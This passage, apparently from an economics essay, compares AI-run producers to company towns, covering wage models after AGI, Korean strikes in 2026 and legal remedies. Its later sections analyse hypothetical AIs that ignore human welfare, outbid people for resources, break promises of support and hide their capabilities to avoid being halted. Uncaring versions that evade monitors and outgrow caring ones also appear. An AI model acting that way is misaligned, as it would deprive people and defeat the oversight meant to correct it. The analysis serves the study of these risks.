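The United States will soon use a similar system of matched records to tie Medicaid, its public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to work. States that have extended Medicaid to more adults must start checking that they meet the work requirement by January 1, 2027, according to CMS (2026), the federal agency in charge. These adults, if aged 19 to 64, must show 80 hours a month of work, community service, education or something equivalent, unless they are exempt, for example because they are pregnant or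 too sick to work. CMS expects the rule to reduce enrollment by about 2.3 million people, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations*.

States will check existing data before they ask the person. They can use unemployment and education records, according to KFF Health News, and claims for earlier medical treatment, according to Healthcare Dive. The person may not have to do anything unless those records are inconclusive, in which case the state can ask for more information. States must check when people apply and when they renew their coverage, and may check more often. People whose hours appear in no database will presumably have the most trouble, and they could easily include someone who works for meals and a room.

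States have had little time to prepare. The rule came out only seven months before the deadline (Holland & Knight, 2026), and states need lists of qualifying medical conditions, links to insurers' data, and procedures for notices and appeals. Nebraska began enforcing the requirement in May 2026. Montana and Arkansas planned to start in July, but Montana would not remove anyone before October and Arkansas would not impose penalties until 2027.

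Earlier state attempts at Medicaid work requirements caused large losses of coverage, which Georgetown CCF's *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026) attributes partly to confusion. In Arkansas, about 18,000 adults lost coverage in 2018, when most people had to report their hours on a website. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019) found no significant rise in employment there. More than 95 percent of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Automatic checks could prevent some of these mistakes, since Arkansas relied more heavily on self-reporting. How many they prevent will depend on how complete the records are.

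Under the rule, a worker can keep her coverage if she changes jobs or volunteers for 80 hours a month, so no single employer controls her medical care. But the rule makes losing a job worse, and it would be harder to satisfy if little paid work were left. If machines left each person 40 hours of paid work a month, a worker would have to make up the other 40 by volunteering or studying.

### What software adds to a company store

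None of these systems is a worker's employer, landlord and shop at the same time. Luna manages staff but does not own their homes, and Jharkhand's devices control access to grain for people who do not work for the state. A producer that combined these functions could do several things that were slow or expensive for a coal company.

Automation could let a producer cut people off immediately. The operators at Paint Creek had to pay guards to evict strikers, and the violence led to a Senate investigation. A producer that controlled the locks, electricity and shop accounts through software could shut a striker out in seconds and let her back in when she agreed to its terms. She would be worse off without an agreement as soon as the dispute began. The threat would also be easier to believe because it would be so easy to carry out.

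Software also makes it easy to offer each person different terms. Suppose two technicians do the same work. One would accept no less than 20, and the other, who has savings, no less than 40. A producer that posts a single rate must pay each of them 40 to keep both, or 80 in total. If its shop and rent records show which of them has savings, it can pay that one 40 and the other 20, or 60 in total. The only example of unequal terms among these cases is the $2 difference in hourly pay at Andon Market, and nothing suggests that Luna based it on what the women had to live on. Workers can fight such differences more easily if they can compare their pay, as Luna's small staff could.

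Employers have always been able to watch their workers, but they used to need people to do it. The Carnbroe ironworks needed a clerk to find the men who had spent too little at its store, a check that software could make after every purchase. Apps already track care workers between clients, and Luna used security cameras to see who was on the phone. In a company town, purchase records would also show how much food a family had bought and how long its money would last, which would be useful to an employer expecting a strike. Employers may not use such records well, though. Luna had cameras and its own written policy, but still let the late shifts go on for months.

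The last difference is how far a mistake spreads. A storekeeper who misread an account hurt one miner, who could go back and argue. Robodebt made the same mistake about hundreds of thousands of people, and Jharkhand's rule on unsold grain cut supplies to shops across the state. The damage would be worse where one record controlled several necessities. If the technician's wage, lease, shop account and clinic all depended on the same record, and the software wrongly marked her absent from work, she could lose all four on the same day. Even if she had the right to have a person review the decision, she would need food and shelter until the review ended.

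## What would people be paid for the work that machines leave?

A producer whose machine can do the technician's job will pay her no more than the machine costs. Suppose the machine does an hour of her work for $3. In an eight-hour day she can earn at most $24, which covers the $20 she needs for necessities. If a better machine does the same hour for $1, she can earn at most $8, which doesn't cover them. If automation also cuts the cost of her necessities to $6 a day, her pay can cover them again.

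At the highest wage the producer would offer, the hours she must work each day are

price of a day's necessities ÷ machine's cost per hour

| Machine's cost per hour | Necessities per day | Most she can earn in eight hours | Hours she must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $20 | $24 | 6.7 |
| $1 | $20 | $8 | 20 |
| $1 | $6 | $8 | 6 |

She needs to work less in the last case than in the first, even though the most she can earn has fallen by two thirds. Whether people could live on the work that machines leave therefore depends on whether automation cuts the price of necessities as fast as it cuts the cost of replacing workers.

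### The value of the computing a person saves

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where pay would settle after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do all the work people do, given enough computing power. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy machines use as part of that computing power.

The argument distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so if the economy keeps growing, either the amount of this work or its value must grow without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and delivering goods. Supplementary work is work that doesn't have to expand, or soar in price, for the economy to grow. Restrepo suggests that crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges might qualify.

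Computing power keeps growing in this model, but the number of people does not. If only people did some kind of bottleneck work, the rest of the economy would outgrow it, so computers eventually take over all such work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. An hour of a person's work is then worth the computing it saves:

hourly wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace an hour of her work

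If replacing the technician for an hour takes 30 units of computing, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth 10 cents, she earns $3 an hour. Her pay stays above zero because computing used to do her job can't be used for something else. But if better software does the job with 10 units, she earns $1. Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually stop, and the wage depends on how far they go before then.

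Supplementary work that people still do pays less than this formula gives, because firms would automate it if it paid more. A job can therefore remain because its wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

Wages in this model stop growing while output continues to grow with computing, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21 as of 2023. On these figures, eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. But Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

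Workers can receive a smaller share of income without being paid less. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. In his thought experiment, a small group of workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce moves into a zone without AI, where they produce what they did before AGI. If the wider economy paid them less than that, moving them there would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so it must pay them at least as much as they could produce in the zone.

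This result covers workers as a group, and some of them could still lose badly. Once software can do every task that people with a particular skill can do, their pay drops to the cost of the computing that does the same work. The drop is gradual if computing is scarce and firms automate a little at a time, but sudden if firms have plenty of computing and are only waiting for software that works.

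The thought experiment also fails if AI needs the same land or energy as the zone. Restrepo replies that combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." West Virginia's miners did not own the land around them, so any rise in its value would have gone to the coal companies. An AI-run producer that owned the land and the power stations would gain in the same way.

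### Wages that rise before they fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change as automation advances. In their model, tasks are automated in order of how much computing they require, starting with the least. Production needs every task, so as machines produce more of what they can do, the remaining human tasks become more valuable and wages rise. Later, too many people compete for too few tasks, and wages fall.

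Workers lose their advantage over machines entirely when

share of tasks automated = capital ÷ (capital + labor)

In Korinek and Suh's illustration, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labor. Wages begin to plunge when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, and they fall by about 85 percent. When machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or 91 percent, there are more than enough people to do the 9 percent that only people can do. The other people work on tasks that machines can also do, and everyone earns what a unit of capital earns.

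More capital postpones this point, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
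| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some stay human for good | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the model's starting values, a collapse leaves wages about 64 percent below their initial level. In the two AGI scenarios, wages then stay there while output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. Wages could rise again if AI also sped up research. But if production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, workers do badly even under business as usual. In a simulation where 10 percent of income goes to the owners of that resource, wages peak after about 10 years.

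These dates follow from the inputs, and the 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The order of events is more reliable than the timing, and because of that order, rising wages during early automation would be poor evidence about what comes later. A fall in labor's share of income also doesn't prove that wages are falling. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that automation raises wages while lowering labor's share, as long as that share is above a level that depends on capital per worker.

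Korinek and Suh also asked what would happen if a government held automation back to keep wages growing. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government would not need to act until year 14. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of what it could have produced.

### Could pay fall below the cost of living?

None of these wages is guaranteed to buy enough food. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below the cost of survival within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

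Barnett treats AI that can do any job as a vast number of extra workers. If factories and tools multiply as fast as these workers do, each worker stays as productive as before. But nobody can multiply land, so Barnett uses a formula that includes it:

output = technology × labor^a × capital^b × land^c, where a + b + c = 1

Suppose c is 0.1, so landowners receive a tenth of all income. If labor and capital both grow a thousandfold and land stays the same, output grows about 500-fold. Wages halve, while the rent on each acre rises 500-fold. An hour's pay then rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Technology that doubled output would restore the old wage but also double rents. Workers whose food needs land would find it harder to feed themselves even if their wages had not fallen.

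In the past, wages had a floor. When pay fell below what people needed to live, the population shrank, so workers became scarcer and could earn more. Barnett points out that AI workers remove this floor, because employers can use them to replace people who starve. The new floor is the cost of running an AI worker, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages high for many years after AGI arrives, but bases the long-run forecast on physical limits to innovation. If productivity grew 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect growth to stop eventually, but it gives little reason to expect that within a century, so the odds on timing remain guesses. Barnett also stresses that people could live on dividends, public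 support or charity even if their wages were too low to live on.

The best-known reply uses comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each party does the work for which it gives up the least. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) imagines a unit of computing that could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000. An appointment with a human doctor is worth only $200. Using the computing for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the human doctor keeps the job although the AI is five times better at it.

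This works while computing is scarce. Suppose firms build so much computing that an extra unit adds only $500 in engineering. They would move computing into medicine until an extra unit added only $500 there too. The human doctor does a fifth as much as that unit, so her appointment would be worth $100. Restrepo makes the same point about countries. When one is much larger than its trading partner, it may produce both goods and set the price of each. Smith answers that a richer society would keep finding valuable uses for AI, so the value of extra computing would never fall this way. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing levels off instead, and wages level off with it.

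Comparative advantage shows that people would have useful work to do, but not how much they would earn. Barnett notes that the principle would hold even if wages were too low to buy food. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a reply to a similar argument, adds that comparative advantage does not determine how many jobs there would be or who would gain.

Smith makes an exception for resources that people and AI both need. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but the city land under their stables became more valuable for other uses. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into computing, they might bid up its price until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith thinks this is unlikely, partly because energy is not the only limit on making chips (the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years) and because governments would step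 in. In a 2026 introduction to the essay, Smith calls for laws to keep data centers from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

Smith and Barnett therefore agree on the danger and differ mainly on whether it will happen. The technician could face it even without a worldwide shortage. If the producer owns the only local power station, it can choose to run more computers instead of heating her flat.

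### High pay while machines still need people

People could earn much more before machines can do everything, especially if AI can do office work before it can do physical work. *The industrial explosion*, by the research group Forethought, describes a period in which AI systems direct people who still do manual work. Forethought estimates that this could double what each worker produces, and that better management could triple what firms produce. Wages for physical labor might rise as a result.

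They might not if millions of former office workers took up manual jobs. Forethought adds that pay might become more equal if AI directed workers' movements, because one worker could then more easily replace another. A technician who knows which pipe to open, for example, would then lose that advantage over a newcomer who gets instructions from AI through an earpiece.

How long such a period lasts depends partly on how fast factories can build robots. By Forethought's count, fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have ever been made. Forethought tentatively expects that once robots can do all physical work, their number will at first double every few years. Even if it doubled every year, it would take about 15 years to grow from 100,000 to 3 billion. However, Forethought expects the doubling to speed up, and machines that do not look like people can also replace human workers.

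The remaining tasks can become more valuable even when nobody new is hiring. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together, so one bad step spoils the product. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a worker divides ten hours equally between two tasks, and each hour adds 0.1 to a task's quality. Her output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over one task and does it only as well as she did, she can spend all ten hours on the other. Output then doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and her income can rise.

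The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth cannot speed up much until machines do the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back, which he calls weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate what happens to these weak links. Labor's share of income falls to zero if machines eventually do every task, as in Restrepo's model, but capital's share falls to zero if people keep some essential tasks for good. In their baseline case, the human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, and capital keeps about a third of income.

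Workers could thus receive almost all income or almost none, depending on whether there remain a few essential tasks that machines can't do. Even if such tasks remain, the income goes to the people who can do them. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, a shrinking group of workers can earn ever more while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine brings in.

### When customers want a person

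Some work might keep its value because a person does it. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) expect cheap AI products to make human work a mark of status. They say customers might pay extra for another person's attention, as in therapy or care; for an object's human origin, as with handmade pottery; and for someone to hold responsible, such as a doctor or an engineer.

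Some evidence supports the second. McGurk and Khachaturov cite experiments in which people valued the same picture more highly when its label named a human artist, and auctions in which even a little AI involvement sharply lowered what people would pay for art. But these studies measure current preferences, and nobody has yet shown that demand for human work rises with its price, as it does for some luxury goods. The value of responsibility, by contrast, comes largely from laws that require a licensed person, and legislators can change those laws.

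Restrepo doubts that the human touch would keep wages rising. An AI therapist that is always available and never tires might win over patients who now insist on a person, and human therapists' pay would then have the same ceiling as everyone else's. McGurk and Khachaturov think that in professional care the patient is paying for a person's choice to attend to them. If they are right, computing cannot substitute for that choice, and the ceiling would not apply. People already form attachments to AI companions, which supports Restrepo's view, though McGurk and Khachaturov argue that those users often had no human alternative.

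Even without a ceiling, pay depends on how much customers spend and how many workers share the money. If the owners of the machines spend $20,000 a day on human service and 1,000 people provide it, each worker earns an average of $20 a day. If 2,000 people provide it, the average is $10. McGurk and Khachaturov accept that the premium may be high for each worker and still support few livelihoods. Korinek and Suh find that jobs reserved for people, such as those of priests and judges, can sustain wages across the economy, but only if there are enough of these jobs.

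### One producer or several

Restrepo assumes that markets are competitive, as do Korinek and Suh. In such markets, employers bid pay up to what a worker is worth to them. A producer without rivals has no reason to pay that much. Suppose the machine costs $3 an hour, and the producer can supply the technician's necessities for $6 a day. Her day's work saves eight hours of machine time, or $24, so the producer gains $18 a day by supplying her necessities in return for her work instead of running the machine.

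The bargaining formula divides that $18. She gets her necessities plus $9 if b is one half, or plus $1.80 if b is one tenth. The producer could also pay her the full $24 and charge $22.20 for food and housing, which would leave her with the same $1.80. If it could then supply her necessities for $4, her $1.80 would rise by only 20 cents. If the machine's cost fell to 50 cents an hour, her work would save the producer $4 a day, less than the $6 it costs to keep her. Cotton planters reached a similar point when machines could pick the crop and chemicals could kill the weeds.

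Competition would help her only if it covered both her pay and what she buys. If she has no bargaining skill and no other income, a day's work leaves her with roughly these amounts after necessities:

| | One seller of necessities | Competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| One employer | $0 | $0 |
| Competing employers | $0 | $18 |

A lone seller can charge her nearly all of the $24 that competing employers pay her, and a lone employer need not pay her much more than the $6 that competing sellers charge for her necessities. Competition can still protect her when the same firms employ her and sell to her, as long as she can move between them. Coal companies employed miners and also ran stores that sold to them, and Fishback's evidence suggests that competition for miners kept most store prices close to those elsewhere.

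Competition among the firms that sell AI hurts a worker whom AI can replace in one respect, because it makes machines cheaper. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that such workers earn exactly the price of AI while firms are still switching to it, so a monopoly that keeps AI expensive also keeps their wages higher. With the values used in their simulations, these workers would earn about 41 percent more under a monopolist that charges twice its costs than under competition, but the economy would produce less. They conclude that all workers would be better off under competition if the government shared out the gains through taxes.

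Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, reach a less favorable conclusion about monopoly. In their model of a country that imports its AI, displaced workers' real wages may fall when cheap AI arrives and fall again when its seller raises the price. Firms that use AI then face higher costs, which raises the prices of what workers buy. Suppose a monopolist doubles the cost of the technician's machine from $1 to $2 an hour, which raises the most she can earn in a day from $8 to $16. If the same machines produce everything she needs, her necessities could rise from $6 to $12 a day, and she would still have to work six hours to pay for them.

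## Could people who depend on an AI-run producer still hold out for better terms?

A worker whose pay has fallen to the price of a machine can still refuse to work and try to make that refusal expensive. The most a strike can cost the producer is

output lost per day × days the strike can last

and the strike lasts only until replacements arrive or the strikers run out of food, whichever comes first.

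Suppose 50 technicians work at a plant that makes $10,000 worth of goods a day. The producer needs 30 days to bring in replacements, and the technicians can feed themselves for 40 days. If they can stop the whole plant, a strike could cost the producer up to $300,000. If automation keeps nine tenths of the plant running, the loss falls to $1,000 a day, or at most $30,000. If the producer owns the only food shop and closes the strikers' accounts, they have only the food in their kitchens, which would last perhaps three days.

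| Situation | Lost per day | Days | Total loss | Loss per striker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant stops, strikers have their own food | $10,000 | 30 | $300,000 | $6,000 |
| Machines do most of the work, strikers have their own food | $1,000 | 30 | $30,000 | $600 |
| Plant stops, producer controls food | $10,000 | 3 | $30,000 | $600 |
| Machines do most of the work, producer controls food | $1,000 | 3 | $3,000 | $60 |

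A producer that considered only this strike would pay up to the amount in the last column to avoid it. Public relief for strikers would raise that amount from $60 to $600 but could not restore the $6,000.

Automation can also give a few people more leverage than before. If the plant needs only five technicians but its robots cannot run without them, those five can still shut it down. If they have their own food, they could cost the producer $60,000 each.

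### What organized workers won in 2026

Hyundai's workers in South Korea went on strike in the summer of 2026 partly because of Atlas, a humanoid robot that had not yet reached their factories. Atlas is made by Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns. Hyundai plans to use it at a plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, at first to put parts in order for the assembly line. It expects Atlas to assemble components by 2030, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026).

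*Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hyundai's union wanted a veto over humanoid robots and that 92 percent of voters authorized a strike. The union also asked for fixed monthly pay for some workers, because robots might reduce their paid hours before eliminating any jobs. Pay was still the main dispute, according to Huxiu's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026).

The strikes lasted 60 hours and stopped production for about 120, because the plants run two shifts. Industry sources put the loss at 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Hyundai's own estimate was more than 1 trillion won, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026). Even the lower figure comes to about 25 million won, or $18,000, for each of the union's 39,638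 members. Lost sales overstate lost profit, though, and the company may have made some of those cars later.

The company had already made an offer by mid-July, so a comparison with the final deal gives a rough idea of what further pressure achieved:

| | Offer in July | Final deal |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in monthly base pay | 89,000 won | 100,000 won |
| Performance bonus | 350 percent of monthly pay | 400 percent of monthly pay |
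| Additional cash | 10 million won | 12.7 million won |
| Company shares | 15 | 15 |

Hyundai also promised to hire 500 technical workers by 2028 and dropped its damages claims against the union. The deal passed with 61.55 percent of votes cast (최, 2026, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*). On robots, the union won only a promise that the company would share information about new projects and that the two sides would "jointly respond" to industry changes.

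The union therefore got more money but not control over the machines. It may have given up the veto in return for money, since pay mattered more to many members. It will probably have less leverage next time. Hyundai plans to raise the Georgia plant's capacity to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028, which could let it replace some of the production lost to a Korean strike. According to Huxiu, that plant opened with about one robot for every two employees, compared with one for every seven at a traditional car plant.

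Memory chip workers did much better. Samsung's largest union planned a general strike for May 21, and the company settled the day before. The union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, had said in April that an 18-day strike would cost 18 trillion won in operating profit, according to *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"* (권, 2026). If Choi was right, Samsung would have lost about as much profit in one day as Hyundai says it lost in sales over the summer.

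Some Samsung employees stood to receive bonuses of about $400,000, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). Staff in the division that makes televisions and phones got a settlement payment of 6 million won, or about $4,300. Samsung attributes the gap to the divisions' different financial results, according to Lee's *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (2026).

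At SK hynix, another Korean chipmaker, employees share 10 percent of operating profit. The company expected their share for 2026 to total 25 trillion won, or roughly 700 million won for each of about 35,000 employees, according to *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026). *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that the production workers' unions agreed in September that members would take half in cash and half in shares.

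Like the coal royalty, this bonus pool does not shrink when a company replaces workers with machines. But it goes to employees, so someone who lost her job to a machine would presumably lose her share too. The government may also limit what workers can strike for. South Korea's labor ministry has issued guidance that bonuses set as a fixed percentage of profit cannot be the subject of a labor dispute, though Choi says unions can still negotiate over them.

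### Why a few workers can hold more leverage than many

A chokepoint is an input that a producer needs and can get from only one supplier or organized group. At the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, about 250 guards control who enters the terminals. They make up about 2 percent of the ports' workers, but their employers said a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026).

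In November 2026 the employers offered to raise the guards' average annual earnings from just over $170,000 to $198,000. Days later the two sides reached a tentative deal without a strike, according to gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026). For 250 full-time guards, that raise would cost about $7 million a year, little compared with the cost of stopping trade at the country's two busiest container ports. The guards also belong to the dockworkers' union, so employers would have a hard time finding another organized group to replace them at the gates.

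Mohseni proves that a group without such a position gains nothing from being needed. Suppose a producer needs one crew to keep its cooling system running, which is worth 100 to the producer. Three crews could do the job, and each has a fallback worth 20. Like the two technicians in the company town, they undercut each other until the price reaches 20. The price would still be 20 if keeping the system running were worth 1,000.

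If the crews' fallbacks were 20, 25 and 30, the first crew could get up to 25, because it only has to underbid the second. If all three refused to undercut each other, they could demand up to 100. The same reasoning applies to towns or countries that compete to supply an AI-run producer.

### What people would have to contribute or threaten

These disputes involved companies with human owners. An AI-run producer might instead pursue its own goals, a case Mohseni's model covers. The model assumes only that the AI acts as if it had goals that may differ from people's, whether or not it has feelings.

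In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, which counts as 1. The AI does not care about people and leaves them a share only if it gets more of what it wants that way. With people's cooperation, it can turn its own share into output at full productivity. If it leaves people 0.2, its output is 0.8. If cooperation fails, its output is

what it can produce alone − damage people can do to it

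with both measured as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. If the AI is 90 percent independent, it can produce 0.9 alone. It would rather do that than leave people 0.2 and produce 0.8, unless a break would cost it more than 0.1.

In general, the AI will leave people enough to be as well off as they were before AI only if

people's contribution + damage people can do > share people need

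If the AI can produce 90 percent of its potential output without people, they contribute the other 10 percent. If they need 20 percent to live on, the damage they can do must exceed 10 percent of potential output for them to secure it. If the AI were fully independent, the damage would have to exceed 20 percent. People would then be relying entirely on a threat, and the AI would be better off without them.

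People's threats become less effective as the AI grows more productive, unless people can also do more damage. A $10 million loss from a shutdown equals a tenth of output when output is $100 million, but only a hundredth when output is $1 billion.

Meeting the condition only makes a good deal possible. A sufficiently patient or powerful AI can still offer people just enough to keep them cooperating, which may be less than they had before. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions without counting any threat of damage. People contributed enough in 62 percent of them, but ended up better off than before AI in only 37 percent. Those percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

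### Would people become cheap enough to support?

Economic growth could greatly reduce the share of resources needed to support people. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, this share is 1 divided by the factor by which AI multiplies the productivity of resources in human hands. If AI makes those resources five times as productive, people need a share of 0.2. At 20 times, they need 0.05, so a contribution of 0.1 is enough without any threat.

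Holding out stops working when the AI no longer needs people. Their contribution is then zero, and an AI that does not care about them has no reason to leave them even a 0.001 share. The argument from comparative advantage has the same limit, because it also requires people to contribute more than the share they need.

Competition between AI producers would also help only to a limited extent. If two AIs competed for people's cooperation, they would raise their offers until people received the full value of what they contribute. If both AIs were 90 percent independent, that value would still be only 0.1. Copies of the same model, or AIs run by one developer, might not bid against each other at all.

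An AI that needs nothing from people might leave them alone. Barnett has argued that such an AI would also have less reason to harm them, and Mohseni accepts that people would keep what they had if the AI took none of it. But an AI could take it without violence by outbidding people for land, energy and materials. The technician is in a worse position because the producer already owns her home and supplies her food, so she would lose both if it left her alone.

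### How much would an AI have to care?

All of this changes if the AI cares about people. Mohseni measures this with a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the AI considers only its own goals and 1 means that it considers only people's welfare. If the AI no longer needs people, keeping them as well off as before requires a weight of at least

(capability × share needed) ÷ (capability × share needed + people's welfare before AI)

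Capability here is how much the AI can achieve toward its own goals with each unit of resources. In the model, people's earlier welfare is about 0.63. With a needed share of 0.2, the weight must be at least 0.76 if capability is 10, and at least 0.997 if capability is 1,000. The required weight rises with capability because a more capable AI gives up more of its own goals for each unit it leaves to people. The exact values depend on how one measures the two sides' gains.

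The need for nearly perfect care depends on Mohseni's assumption that an AI's use for resources keeps growing relative to people's. In the simulations that made this assumption, about 42 percent of cases required a weight of at least 0.9, but no cases did when the value of the AI's goals did not grow with its capability.

One caring AI might not be enough if many versions compete. Suppose caring versions leave 20 percent of their own resources to people, while other versions leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the uncaring versions and take 30 percent of the resources of those they catch, an uncaring version loses 15 percent on average. It still keeps more than a caring version, so it grows faster and eventually takes over. The average penalty would have to be at least 20 percent to prevent this. This assumes that versions with more resources spread faster, but developers could choose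 to copy the caring ones instead.

An AI that still needs people could promise to support them later. Mohseni points out that this promise is hard to believe, because the AI will have less reason to keep it as it becomes more independent. People might therefore halt its development even if both sides would gain from continuing. But they would have to know when to stop, and an AI that expects them to halt its development has a reason to hide its capabilities.

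### When people own the machines

If AI remains a tool, people would be bargaining with whoever controls it. Human owners may care more about other people than an AI would, but they could also come to need them less. Jan Kulveit and coauthors develop this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). According to Mohseni's summary, states, economies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they relied on human work and thought, and automation would end that reliance. People could lose influence this way without any AI seizing power.

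*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this future with countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need fewer educated workers and taxpayers, so they have less reason to invest in their people or listen to them. Mohseni cites research by the political scientist Michael Ross in support of the link between taxes and accountability. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on machines for production and defense could become similarly independent of its citizens, and it would have less to fear from a strike.

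The history of company towns supports part of this argument. United Fruit built schools and hospitals largely to keep workers it needed, and cotton planters stopped housing tenants once machines could do their work. But governments also support many people whose labor they do not need, including retirees. Congress rescued the miners' pensions in 2019, long after most of the union's members had lost their jobs to machines. Those miners could vote, while many of the Black tenants displaced from cotton farms could not. Oil wealth does not always lead to neglect either. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund.

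Votes are therefore a better answer to this argument than competition for workers, because people can vote even if no employer needs them. But votes work only if officials carry out what voters decide. In the past, a government that ignored an election still needed soldiers, police and clerks to follow its orders, and some of them could refuse. If machines did those jobs, whoever controlled the machines could more easily ignore the result.

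Property could also protect people who no longer work. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from what they own, provided that humans and AIs accept the same laws. That would help someone with shares in AI companies more than the technician, who owns neither her home nor the plant. If AI systems enforce property rights, people also depend on those systems, or on any human owners who control them, to uphold their claims.

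The argument that people would be supported because it would cost so little is more convincing when humans own the AI-run producers. A fully independent AI that did not care about people would give them nothing, however little they needed. Human owners willing to give away even 1 percent of their income could support everyone else if growth brought the cost below 1 percent of that income. People would be in more danger if the owners wanted to control them, since withholding food or housing can be useful even to an owner who could easily afford to provide it.

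Some people would keep their leverage much longer than others as AI becomes more independent. Mohseni simulated a society in which 5 percent of the population controls something AI needs, such as computing. Until the AI is 92 percent independent, that group stays at least as well off as before AI, even if the AI gives its welfare no weight. When the AI is only half independent, everyone else stays as well off as before only if the AI gives their welfare a weight of at least 0.81. The gap arises because the simulation assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If the majority matched the small group on both, it would not need the AI to give its welfare any weight at that stage.

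### Which assumptions matter most?

The pessimistic result combines several assumptions, and people would do better if some of them turned out to be wrong:

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all necessary work, including building chips and robots | People still contribute something that AI needs |
| AI's output grows faster than the damage people can do | A threat could still protect people |
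| AI or its owners want the resources people live on | People could keep those resources and live without AI's help |
| Nobody reliably enforces people's claims to income or property | People could live on public support or income from property |
| AI's use for resources keeps growing relative to people's | An AI that cared moderately about people would support them |

The first assumption matters most for workers' leverage, and it was not yet true in 2026. Samsung's chip workers could threaten such large losses because the company could not make memory chips without them, and AI data centers need those chips. Robots may eventually do that work, but new jobs for people could appear as machines take over old ones. Mohseni assumes that people's contribution will shrink but does not predict how quickly.

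The technician would be most likely to win better terms if the remaining workers bargained together while the plant still needed them, and if they had a food supply that the producer could not cut off.

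## Which legal remedies would still work against an AI-run producer?

A law could guarantee the technician a food supply that she cannot win by bargaining. But each legal remedy depends on something the law may not provide, such as a second shop or another employer.

| Remedy | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in cash | Independent sellers | The producer owns the only shop |
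| Right to quit | Another employer or source of support | Other employers use machines too |
| Right to strike | Work that would be missed | Machines keep the plant running |
| Human review of dismissals | A reviewer with power to overrule software | The worker runs out of food while waiting |
| Duty to serve everyone | A regulator who can control prices | The worker has no income |
| Separate employer and supplier | Owners who act independently | The same AI runs both businesses |
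| Public provision | A state that can tax the producer | The producer moves its profits abroad |
| Shares in output | Courts that enforce ownership | The producer hides its earnings |

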